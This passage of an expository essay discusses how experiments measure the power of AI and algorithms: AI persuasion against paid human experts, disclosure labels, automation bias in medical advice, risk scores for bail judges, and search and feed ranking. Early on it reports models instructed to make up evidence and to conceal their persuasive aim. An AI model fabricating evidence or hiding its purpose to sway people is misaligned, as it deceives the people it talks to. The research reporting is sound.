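The experiments suggest that falsehoods don't persuade better than facts. The researchers told one model to make up evidence whenever that would persuade better than the truth. It made slightly more inaccurate claims than the same model with the ordinary facts-and-evidence prompt, but it was no more persuasive. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers adjusted for the total number of claims. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK government institute that helped run the study, suggests that a model making many claims may run out of reliable facts and use weaker material.

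The loss of accuracy was avoidable. Training the open models to imitate persuasive conversations made them about 5 percentage points more accurate without changing how persuasive they were. But an actor who cares only about persuasion has little reason to check the facts, and the audience may not check them either. In the later experiments with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

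### AI against expert humans

Earlier comparisons with humans gave mixed results. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies in which AI was, on average, about as persuasive as people. Most of those people were not experts and had little reason to try hard. Hackenburg and colleagues set out to test whether AI could beat skilled persuaders who were well paid for persuading.

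Four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026 included 18,978 conversations. The first three covered ten UK policies that the debaters had chosen as the ones they could argue for best. Participants chatted by text with either a human or an AI prompted to use facts and evidence, without being told which. The AI models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants in the control arm chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

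| Human persuaders | Number | Pay and preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 an hour; £10 for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24 an hour; about £8 bonus per conversation; prizes up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour; a week's notice of the issues; same prizes | 6.9 | 5.9 |
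| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour; about £8.50 bonus per conversation; same prizes; 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | As above, with about £10 bonus and 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The selected laypeople were the best of 1,154 who competed in a four-round persuasion tournament. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and the typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations on the job. No individual did better than the AI average. The highest estimate for any human was 9.9 points, for one of the coached debaters.

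The coaching tool let debaters talk with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Afterward, they wrote longer messages with about 50% more claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only about 1 point, which could be chance. They trailed the AI in the same study by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points after it.

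These figures are all in points, but the paper also reports one difference in probability. Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with the various groups of humans. In Dahl's form, the actor is a campaign choosing who does its texting, and the means is using an AI instead of a person. The respondents are UK adults who oppose a policy, the scope is whether they end up supporting it, and the amount is 0.165 after statistical adjustment. This is about three times what one would get by reading the lead of 5 or 6 points as a percentage, partly because opponents had more room to move and partly because many of them crossed the midpoint.

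### Speed and length

The AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. To test whether this explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues added an arm in which the AI had to wait about 92 seconds before each reply and write messages as short as the debaters'. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

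This is an unusually direct test of what Dahl called the means. The models and their knowledge stayed the same, so the base of their power was nearly unchanged, but they could not use it as quickly. The restriction reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points, so its power depended partly on the means, much as Dahl's power over Jones depended on whether he asked or threatened. The slowed-down AI still moved people by nearly 10 points. The rate at which the AI supplied information can account for all of its lead over the coached debaters, but for less than a third of its total effect.

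Several other findings suggest that information is the reason. Slowing the AI down cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned fell by almost 12 points each, while their sense of being understood fell by about 7. The number of claims also predicted how persuasive each group of humans was, and adjusting for the number of claims removed the AI's advantage over them.

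The evidence doesn't show exactly how more information persuades people. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that a particular person finds convincing. People might also take many arguments as a sign of a strong case without thinking much about any of them. The experiment changed speed and length together, so it can't separate their effects. The slower AI also seemed more human to participants, which could have changed how they responded.

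The result also depends on the chat interface. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to stop humans from using AI-written text, and humans couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A real campaign worker could prepare answers and paste them in, which would remove part of the AI's advantage in speed. Other professionals, such as experienced salespeople, or someone the listener already knew and trusted might also do better than debaters.

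### Real money for charity

People can change a rating without giving up any money. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested persuasion with donations, giving people a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a company that had raised over £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers instructed to explain concretely what donations achieve.

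Online participants who talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average than those who had a neutral chat. Human canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence, less than a third of the AI's effect. The AI had a much smaller advantage over the canvassers in getting people to give anything at all. Participants were 6.0 percentage points more likely to donate when the charity used the AI instead of a human canvasser.

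The formula for ratings also applies to pence. The AI's lead of 14.7 pence means M averages 0.147 across all thresholds from 0 to 100 pence. Since M is only 0.06 at the lowest threshold, it must be larger at higher thresholds. So most of the AI's advantage came from getting people to give larger amounts. The paper also reports that donors in the AI arm gave 12.9 pence more on average than donors in the canvasser arm. That figure is harder to interpret because the two groups chose to give after different conversations and may have been different kinds of people.

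The donation study is evidence that the AI's lead extends beyond survey answers. But it involved only £1 that people had just received, and the persuasion was by text. Canvassers might do better by voice or in person.

### How long the effects last

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted all the participants again. Among the 2,782 who re-rated their policies, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger. People who had taken part in the charity experiment received another £1, and the earlier conversations no longer had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

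That 1.9 points of the effect remained suggests that at least some people had changed their minds, since someone who only wanted to please the researchers would have little reason to give the same answer months later. But the drop also makes the immediate effects seem a much weaker measure of power over later events, such as an election the following year. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but these trials did not test that.

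It is also unclear how often people would have such conversations if researchers weren't paying them. Participants in the policy experiments talked for a median of 14 minutes. Tadepalli accepts that AI is extremely persuasive in studies but argues that there is no evidence of this outside them. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, similarly thinks that AI's lead over professionals probably does not hold outside the lab.

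### When people know what the AI is trying to do

The models in the *Science* experiments were told to hide their goal, and some newer trials show how much hiding it matters. For *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults chat in late July 2026 with a version of GPT-5.6 that used the same facts-and-evidence prompt. Support for the policies rose by 12.6 points in one group and by 13.1 in a second, which saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated. It rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, which saw the label together with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim.

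The 12.6-point figure is the change between participants' two answers. There was no neutral control group, and the researchers chose issues on which AI had been persuasive before, so the figure is weak evidence about whether GPT-5.6 is more persuasive than older models. The comparison between the groups was randomized, however. Disclosing the instructions reduced persuasion by almost 7 points, so a campaign that hides its purpose gets about twice the effect of one that discloses it.

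Orchinik and Rand (2026) found a similar reduction with a much vaguer warning in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. They told some of their 3,208 American participants that people can prompt AI models to persuade, and that such models may present information selectively. This warning cut the change in attitudes by 48%. Also telling participants which side the chatbot would take made no significant further difference.

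The researchers caution that the overall change in attitudes is not a clean estimate of the chatbots' causal effect. The chatbots argued against each participant's starting view unless it was near the middle, so ordinary changes of mind could account for some of the movement, as they could in the Canadian and Polish election experiments. Comparing people who were and weren't warned avoids this problem because such changes affect both groups equally.

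The AI label probably failed because it told people nothing new. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had been talking with a chatbot. When people are unsure whether they are talking with an AI, what they believe may affect how much they are persuaded. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which everyone talked with an AI, but some participants thought it was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people in the pilot studies thought an AI's position was fixed, so they may have seen little point in trying to change it.

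## Does following an AI's advice show that the AI had power?

Most people who ask an AI model for advice say afterward that they took it. In the UK AI Security Institute's trial of personal advice, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, about 75% said so. A high follow rate doesn't by itself show that the AI had power. The drivers also did what the man on Dahl's street corner commanded, but they would have done it anyway. To calculate M, we subtract from the follow rate how often people would have done the same thing without the advice.

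### The trial of personal advice

Each participant chose to talk about health, careers or relationships. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. In eight versions, GPT-4o gave personal advice. These versions differed in whether the prompt stressed safety, whether it asked for specific actions, and whether the model had personal information about the user. In the ninth, the control, people talked with GPT-4o about a hobby or interest. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants reported whether they had followed the advice.

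Of those who had talked about a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the AI's advice. Of the three features that varied, only personal information made a reliable difference (M of about 0.04). The researchers also had an AI model rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the advice was, and found no clear relation between these stakes and the follow rate, which stayed above 60% even for advice with high or very high stakes. People who described their problem as very severe followed advice least often, but 62% of them still did.

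M is the share of participants who followed the advice minus the share who would have done the same things unadvised. With a follow rate of 75%, M is 0.15 if 60% would have done the same things unadvised, 0.65 if 10% would have, and zero if 75% would have. The unadvised share could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the follow rate shows only that M lies between −0.25 and 0.75. The follow rate for high-stakes advice also leaves M uncertain, because the unadvised share is unknown there too. Few people change careers in any given fortnight, which suggests that M is large, but people who bring up a career change with a chatbot may already be about to make one.

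In the control arm, 59.5% of people also reported following GPT-4o's advice, as the model often made suggestions even when the subject was a hobby. This is about 16 percentage points below the 75% in the treatment arm, but the difference doesn't show how much the advice changed what people did, because the two arms involved different actions. One person may have gone to see a doctor, while another may have tried a new board game. The 59.5% is not the share of people who would have seen the doctor without being told to. It does show that a majority will report following even casual suggestions, which makes the 75% less impressive.

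The control arm is a much better comparison for well-being, because everyone answered the same questions about it. Right after the conversation, people who got personal advice felt slightly worse than people in the control arm, who had talked about hobbies, but the difference was gone at the follow-up. Advice based on personal information left people better off at the follow-up than advice without it, but no better off than the control arm.

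Follow rates can also miss influence. If GPT-4o advises someone to resign and she asks for a raise instead, she has not followed the advice, but she might have done nothing without it. One result hints that the advice influenced some of the people who followed it: people were more likely to follow advice that surprised them, which they were presumably less likely to have planned on already. But the researchers did not randomize how surprising the advice was, and they relied on participants' own reports of what they did.

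### Answers before and after advice

A common way to look for influence is to have people answer a question, show them advice, and let them revise. When the answers are numbers, the usual summary is the weight on advice:

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{initial answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial answer}}$$

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells in a tissue sample are cancerous, an AI system estimates 40%, and the pathologist settles on 35%. The weight on advice is (35 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 0.75. It would be 0 if she had ignored the advice, 1 if she had adopted it, and negative if she had moved away from it. If the AI had also estimated 20%, the formula would divide by zero, which is reasonable because we couldn't tell from her agreement whether the AI had influenced her.

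People can give advice a large weight and still barely change their answers, because the distance they move is the weight multiplied by their initial disagreement with the advice. Someone who gives full weight to advice 2 points from her initial answer moves 2 points, while someone who gives a weight of 0.2 to advice 50 points away moves 10. An AI that tells users what they want to hear could therefore have a weight near 1 and barely change their answers.

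*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which medical experts made such estimates before and after seeing AI advice. The classification depended on whether the estimate was above or below 25%. In 67 of 560 assessments with AI support, the experts changed their classification to match the AI's. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgment in 38. The AI thus seems to have changed about 12% of the classifications and made them slightly worse overall.

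The paper reports a rate of about 7% (38 of 560 assessments) for automation bias, the tendency to go along with wrong automated advice. But the 560 include assessments where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the chance that an expert who was right would give in to wrong advice must be higher.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) has the counts needed to work out that chance. Chanda, Wies and colleagues built CORA, an AI system that answers medical questions and cites sources. Each of 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions, saw CORA's answers and sources, and could then change their own answers.

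| | Right after advice | Wrong after advice |
|---|---|---|
| Right before advice | 498 | 23 |
| Wrong before advice | 110 | 105 |

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician switched to the right answer 64% of the time (110 of 171). When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer 35% of the time (17 of 48).

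These counts also show how often a physician and an AI can agree without the AI influencing the decision. In 473 of the 736 decisions, the physician and CORA had independently reached the right answer. A follow rate would count nearly all of those as advice followed, even though CORA hadn't changed the physician's answer.

As in the election experiments, before-and-after comparisons also count changes of mind that the AI didn't cause. Physicians gave up 23 right answers, 17 of them after wrong advice. CORA had apparently agreed with the other 6, so something else must have changed the physicians' minds. Such comparisons can also understate the AI's influence, because someone who has just committed to an answer may be reluctant to drop it.

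The physicians' trust in CORA depended heavily on its sources. When CORA was wrong, physicians abandoned a right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one source supported CORA's answer, but in only 2 of the 25 where they saw no support. These numbers are small. Nobody randomized which answers seemed well supported, so a physician who was already inclined to accept an answer may have read its sources more generously.

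### Deliberately wrong advice

Good advice is a poor test of influence because it often recommends what a competent person would do anyway. Suppose 80% of doctors would reach the right diagnosis alone and 90% reach it after an AI suggests it. The follow rate is 90%, but M is only 0.10. If the AI instead suggests a wrong diagnosis, which 2% of doctors would choose alone and 30% choose after the AI suggests it, M rises to 0.28 even though the follow rate falls to 30%. If researchers pick an error that almost nobody would make unprompted, the second term of M is close to zero, so nearly all of the follow rate reflects the AI's influence.

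Chanda and colleagues waited for the AI to make mistakes. But an AI may make more mistakes on hard questions, where people are also less sure of themselves and easier to sway. Choosing at random who gets the wrong advice keeps this difference in difficulty from distorting the results.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of them got the recommendations unaltered, while the other half got versions with errors that the researchers had planted in three of the six cases.

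The planted errors lowered the physicians' diagnostic reasoning score by 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7). The chance that a physician's top diagnosis was correct fell by 18.3 points. Those averages include the three cases with sound advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the effect on the top diagnosis in those cases was about 37 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted GPT-4o, so some physicians never saw the errors, and the effect on those who did was presumably larger.

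This comparison gives an $M^*$, so it cannot show how much of the gap comes from good advice helping and how much from bad advice hurting.

An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found even larger effects, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers had only simulated the AI, so believing that the suggestions came from an AI was enough to produce this effect.

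Wrong feedback did much less harm in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, where it lowered accuracy by 9.6% among students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. The AI in that study performed poorly, and its users may have learned not to rely on it, whereas Dratsch's radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), which tests AI systems on real medical consultations, makes the related point that high accuracy can make people more likely to accept the remaining errors. If so, AI systems may become more able to mislead people as they improve.

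The size of the effect must also depend on the error, since a subtle mistake will get past more doctors than an absurd one. A trial with planted errors therefore measures the effect of those particular errors. Researchers also cannot plant errors in every setting. The trial of personal advice, for example, used a filter to stop harmful messages from reaching people who were asking about their own health and relationships.

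### Judges who see a risk score

Researchers can also find the second term of M by preparing the advice in every case, hiding it in some, and measuring how often people do what the hidden advice recommends. An experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, used this method. The review *Man and machine* (2026) calls the experiment the first field trial of how AI risk assessments affect judges' decisions.

The risk assessment was the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a defendant's age and criminal history to predict whether, if released, they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula turns these scores into a recommendation either to require cash bail or to release the defendant on a signed promise to return. The researchers calculated the recommendation for every case and randomized whether the judge saw it. The tool is much simpler than a chatbot, but the logic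 of the trial is the same for both.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzed interim data on 1,891 cases. When judges saw the recommendation, their decisions matched it 75.5% of the time, almost exactly the rate at which people followed GPT-4o's personal advice. But judges who did not see the recommendation still matched it 69.9% of the time. The difference, M, is therefore only 0.056 (standard error 0.020).

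*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,855 cases from a similar trial in Utah, run by some of the same researchers. Judges there decided from paper files without a hearing, and they were much harsher than the risk score recommended. Based on the paper's figures, their decisions matched the recommendation in 48.3% of cases when they saw it and 42.3% when they did not.

| | Did what the advice recommended after seeing it | Did so without seeing it | M |
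|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin judges | 75.5% | 69.9% | 0.056 |
| Utah judges | 48.3% | 42.3% | 0.060 |
| People who got personal advice from GPT-4o | 75.6% | Unknown | Unknown |

The score changed about 6% of decisions on balance in both Wisconsin and Utah. The first column makes it look far more powerful in Wisconsin only because the judges there already agreed with it more.

The second column may not show exactly what judges would do if the score did not exist, because a judge who has seen the score in many earlier cases might learn to guess it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such effects of repeated use.

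M also depends on which response one counts. The Wisconsin judges required cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the recommendation and 25.6% with it, so M for requiring bail is almost zero. This is because two opposite effects nearly canceled out. Seeing the recommendation raised the share of defendants who had to pay bail from 43% to 52% where it called for bail, and lowered the share from 15% to 11% where it called for release.

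In Utah, the changes did not cancel out. Judges released 18.3% of defendants without cash bail when they had not seen the score and 23.6% when they had, which gives an M of 0.053 for release. Nearly all of the change came from cases where the score recommended release. In those cases, the share released rose from about 20% to 28%.

### Changed decisions and better decisions

None of this shows whether the judges decided better. To find out, we would want to count two kinds of mistake: releasing someone who then offends, and requiring bail from someone who would not have offended. The second kind cannot be observed, because nobody knows what a defendant who had to post bail would have done if released without it.

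Ben-Michael and colleagues found a way around this for comparing the two arms. The people who would not offend if released are either released or required to post bail. So

$$P(\text{bail, would not offend}) = P(\text{would not offend}) - P(\text{released, does not offend})$$

The first term on the right is unknown, but randomization makes it the same in both arms apart from chance, so it drops out of the comparison. The change in the judges' total error rate is then the change in the share of defendants who are released and offend, minus the change in the share who are released and do not offend, both of which researchers can observe. This calculation requires that the recommendation affect defendants only through the judge's decision, which is plausible if defendants do not know whether the judge saw it.

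Showing judges the recommendation did not significantly change their error rate in Wisconsin. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that, if the recommendation had decided every case, it would have required bail from more people who did not need it and made more mistakes overall than the judges in predicting violent crime. Giving the score more power in this trial would probably have led to worse decisions.

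In Utah, whether the score improved decisions depends on how one values the outcomes. Imai and colleagues varied the weight given to requiring cash bail, to a new crime, and to regret over bail that turns out to have been unnecessary. The worse one considers cash bail, the more likely it is that decisions made with the score were better, since the score made judges more lenient. For some values, the data don't show which decisions were better. People with different values can accept the same estimate of the score's effect on release and still disagree about whether that effect was an improvement.

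Suppose each decision has a correct answer. Let $c$ be the share of decisions that go from wrong to right after advice, and $s$ the share that go from right to wrong. Accuracy changes by $c - s$, but the share of decisions that change is at least $c + s$. For the physicians who used CORA, $c$ was 14.9% and $s$ was 3.1%, so their accuracy rose by 11.8 percentage points, while at least 18% of their answers changed.

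A trial can find no effect on the quality of decisions even when the AI changed many of them. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a trial in which 1,298 people in the UK were given medical scenarios and asked what the condition might be and what to do about it. Some got help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the control arm used other sources. Although such models do nearly perfectly on medical licensing exams, the people who used them did no better than the control arm.

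The conversations seem to be part of the reason. Nature Asia reports that the researchers read 30 of them and found that users often gave the chatbots incomplete or incorrect information, and the chatbots sometimes gave misleading information. The models are also several generations old, and newer ones might ask better questions.

The control arm in this trial is a realistic baseline, but the result concerns accuracy, so it doesn't put a tight limit on the chatbots' influence. If a chatbot led 10% of its users to the right answer and another 10% away from it, compared with what they would have concluded from other sources, it would have changed a fifth of their decisions, but the trial would find no difference in accuracy.

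## How do experiments on ranking and recommendation become measures of power?

A search engine or social media feed has to put something first, so trials can't compare its ranking with no ranking and instead compare one ranking with another. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) uses such comparisons to define a company's performative power as the largest average change it could cause in its platform's users by changing its algorithm. The name comes from earlier work on "performative" predictions, which change the thing they predict. For example, if a video site recommends a video because it expects people to watch it, more people will watch it.

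Hardt and colleagues had competition authorities in mind. Economists usually measure market power by how far a company can raise prices above its costs, or by its share of a market. Both measures are hard to apply to a free search engine or video site, because users pay no price and there is no agreed definition of its market.

### The definition term by term

$$P = \sup_{f \in F} \; \frac{1}{|U|} \sum_{u \in U} E\big[\text{dist}(z(u), z_f(u))\big]$$

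The participants, such as the viewers of a video site, form a set $U$ of size $|U|$. Each action $f$ in the set $F$ is an algorithm the company could use. The value $z(u)$ describes participant $u$ under the current algorithm, such as the minutes a week $u$ spends on political videos, and $z_f(u)$ describes the same participant if the company switched to $f$. These are potential outcomes, like Holland's $Y_c$ and $Y_t$, so nobody can observe both for the same participant.

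The distance, dist, measures how far apart the two outcomes are, and for outcomes measured in minutes it is the absolute difference. $E$ averages over chance in each participant's behavior, and the sum divided by $|U|$ averages over participants. The supremum, sup, is the largest value of this average over all actions in $F$, or the limit it approaches if there is no largest value.

Suppose the site could switch to any of three algorithms, which would change viewing by an average of 10, 25 or 40 minutes a week. Then P is 40. A trial that tested only the 25-minute algorithm would show that P is at least 25, since the largest number in a set can't be smaller than any of the others. The effect of any one action is therefore a lower bound on performative power. It is never an upper bound, and a trial that finds no effect at all is compatible with a very high P. (Trials usually estimate an average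 change rather than an average distance, but the bound still holds, because distances can't cancel out and changes can.)

For one action and a yes-or-no response, P is close to Dahl's M, with the company as A and the choice of $z$ setting the scope. But P's baseline is whatever the company does now, so there is no need to define inaction for a ranking. A company has many values of P. A video site, for example, has one for what viewers watch and another for what kinds of videos creators make, and Hardt and colleagues let the investigator choose which to measure. They also separate power from harm, and suggest treating high performative power as a sign that a regulator should look more closely.

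### Learning and steering

A company that makes money by predicting people can learn how they behave, or it can steer them toward behavior that is easier to predict. For example, a video site might reward creators for making all their videos alike so that it can predict their audiences better.

Let $R(\phi, \theta)$ be the average error of a new algorithm $\theta$ in predicting people who still behave as they did under the old algorithm $\phi$. The error that the company gets after it switches to $\theta$ is

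$$R(\theta, \theta) = R(\phi, \theta) + \big[R(\theta, \theta) - R(\phi, \theta)\big]$$

A company that only learns minimizes the first term on the right, which it can calculate from old data. The bracketed term is the change in error that comes from people behaving differently under the new algorithm. A company that steers takes both terms into account.

Hardt and colleagues prove that steering can reduce the error by at most $4LP$ more than learning does, where $L$ is the most that the error can change per unit of change in people's data. If $L$ is 1 and $P$ is 0.02, the extra reduction is at most 0.08. A company with little performative power might as well treat people's behavior as given, much as a small farmer treats the price of wheat. A company with a lot of power may profit from changing people's behavior, although the theorem doesn't show that it will.

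### Monopoly, personalization and competition

Hardt and colleagues studied what makes performative power larger or smaller with a simple model in which people spend effort or money to change themselves and get a favorable decision from an algorithm. Suppose a video site with no competitors starts to promote videos of at least a certain length. Three creators make videos of 4, 8 and 12 minutes, and each would add up to five minutes to get promoted. With a threshold of 9 minutes, the first creator adds five minutes, the second adds one and the third adds none, for an average of two. No other single threshold gives a higher average. If the site can set a different threshold for each creator, it can make all three add five minutes. In this model, full personalization gives a monopoly the most performative power it can have.

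Alternatives reduce that power. If the creators could get four-fifths of the benefit of promotion elsewhere, they would add only about one minute each. In general,

$$P \le 2L\,\Delta\gamma$$

where $\Delta\gamma$ is the benefit people get from the platform beyond their best alternative, and $L$ is now the largest change in their data that one unit of cost can buy. The 2 allows for people who have already changed in one direction to satisfy the current rule and could go equally far in the other. Even a monopoly has no performative power in this model if people can do just as well without it.

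With two competing companies, P can drop to zero for both, assuming that people always choose the better offer and that neither company will use a rule that loses it money. In equilibrium, both companies already have the most lenient rule they can afford, and if one became stricter, people would go to the other. Similarly, in economics, two sellers of identical goods can be enough to push the price down to cost. Few platforms are so interchangeable, though. And even with P at zero, creators might still pad their videos to meet the threshold that both companies use. If the companies colluded to change it, they could have a monopoly's power again.

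### The Powermeter experiment

Hardt and colleagues calculated their first real lower bound on P from an existing study of search advertising. Moving an advertisement from the second slot to the top slot increased its clicks per display by 0.0048, so P was at least 0.0048. This is a 21% increase, because people clicked on the second slot only about 2.3% of the time.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt then ran an experiment on ordinary search results (*An engine not a camera*, 2024). They had no access to Google's algorithm, so they wrote a Chrome extension, Powermeter, that rearranged the page on the user's own computer. When a participant searched on Google, Powermeter hid the page, picked one of seven arrangements at random and displayed the result, all in about 40 milliseconds. One arrangement, the control, was Google's own. The others swapped two of the top three results, hid advertisements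 or shopping boxes (eye-catching panels of products), or did both. Repeating a search produced the same arrangement, so participants wouldn't see the order change.

Between September 2023 and January 2024, the extension recorded about 57,000 searches that led to a click, made by 85 people in their everyday lives. The researchers dropped clicks from each person's first four days, when knowing they were in a study might have changed their behavior, and clicks on pages the extension couldn't read reliably. That left 45,625 clicks, almost 99% of them on Google.

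Google's top result got 43% of the clicks in its usual place and 24% when Powermeter moved it down one place. M is therefore 0.19 for ranking a result first rather than second. The researchers report this as a 42% drop in the result's clicks, although the rounded rates give 44%. Moving the top result down two places lowered its share of clicks by 27 percentage points, a loss of more than half its clicks.

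The first result got the most clicks on average, whichever result it was, but Google's own choice got more clicks in first place than the results that replaced it. So people click on the top result partly because it is relevant and partly because it is at the top. Similarly, the Wisconsin judges often agreed with a risk score they hadn't seen. The 43% is like a follow rate, and more than half of it would remain if Google ranked the same result second.

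Google also shows a shopping box on some searches. For those searches, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compared pages with and without the extra elements to estimate how adding them affects the top result.

| Change to the page | Share of its clicks that the top result loses |
|---|---|
| Add a shopping box | 23% |
| Add advertisements and a shopping box | 44% |
| Add a shopping box and move the result down one place | 53% |
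| Add advertisements and a shopping box and move the result down one place | 66% |

The 66% corresponds to a loss of about 25 percentage points. It applies only to searches that normally bring up a shopping box, which made up 3.2% of the data. Those searches produced fewer than 2,000 clicks, divided among all the arrangements, so the 66% is much less certain than the 42%.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that these effects, in percentage points, are lower bounds on the search engine's performative power, P. Each search counts as a participant, and $z$ is 1 if the person clicks the result that Google would have put first and 0 otherwise. If the set of actions includes moving that result down two places, P is at least 0.27. If it includes removing the result, P is at least 0.43, because removal eliminates all clicks on it. Allowing more drastic actions can increase P, so an investigator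 needs to explain why the company might plausibly take them.

The proof assumes that rearranging the results of one search doesn't affect what people do in the next. This is reasonable for small changes, which participants in an early test round didn't seem to notice. Larger changes might make people give up on the search engine. An experiment on Bing in a European Commission investigation ended after a week because users were sensitive to the worse results. Powermeter also covered Bing, where position seemed to matter even more than on Google, though the Bing data included only about 600 searches.

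### The Google Shopping case

That investigation was about Google's treatment of rival price-comparison sites. Google had moved them down in its results, often by several places, and had shown its own shopping service in prominent boxes. The Commission fined Google's parent company, Alphabet, €2.42 billion in 2017, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues work through an imaginary case to show how their measurements could help. A rival site gets 80% of its referrals from Google, and 70% of those come while it ranks first or second. They start from the 66% loss for a top result and reduce it by a fifth to allow for a smaller effect in second place. The share of the rival's traffic that Google could redirect is then

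$$0.8 \times 0.7 \times (0.8 \times 0.66) \approx 0.30$$

This calculation is a useful way to get from clicks to the question a regulator cares about, but the 30% is only an illustration. The researchers contacted the 85 participants personally or by email, and these people may not search the way the public does. The Commission did report a similar effect in the UK for a drop of two places, which gives some support to the results of the simple swaps. The calculation also assumes that people who no longer click through to the rival won't reach it some other way.

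### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Political attitudes are a harder test than the choice of a search result, which takes a few seconds and usually doesn't matter much to the person choosing. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Around the 2020 US election, they gave a random group of consenting users a feed with the newest posts first, while the control group kept the usual algorithm.

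People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, notes that some of them spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, which have their own algorithms. On Facebook, the chronological feed raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds and cut uncivil content by almost half. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant change in polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes over three months.

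Two more experiments from the same project also found no detectable effect on polarization. One removed reshared posts from people's feeds, which reduced the share of untrustworthy news sources from 6.2% to 2.5%. The other cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Three months may be too short to change polarization, and politics is only a small part of what people see on Facebook. People with the chronological feed also had friends who still used the algorithm, which could influence what those friends posted.

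The control group was later disputed. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to Facebook's algorithm during the experiment to limit misinformation about voter fraud. They estimated from a separate Meta dataset that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the study.

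The two groups were still randomized and used Facebook during the same months, so the difference between them shows the effect of the chronological feed compared with the algorithm Meta was then running, but perhaps not compared with its ordinary algorithm. Guess and colleagues found that the algorithmic feed had 41% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. If the emergency changes had cut such content by 24% throughout the study, the ordinary algorithmic feed would have had only about 22% less (0.59 / 0.76 ≈ 0.78). This estimate is rough because the two papers define untrustworthy content differently and the periods don't match exactly. It suggests that the ordinary algorithm may still have limited such content, though much less than the study implied.

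Courthouse News reports that the original authors replied to the criticism. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely.

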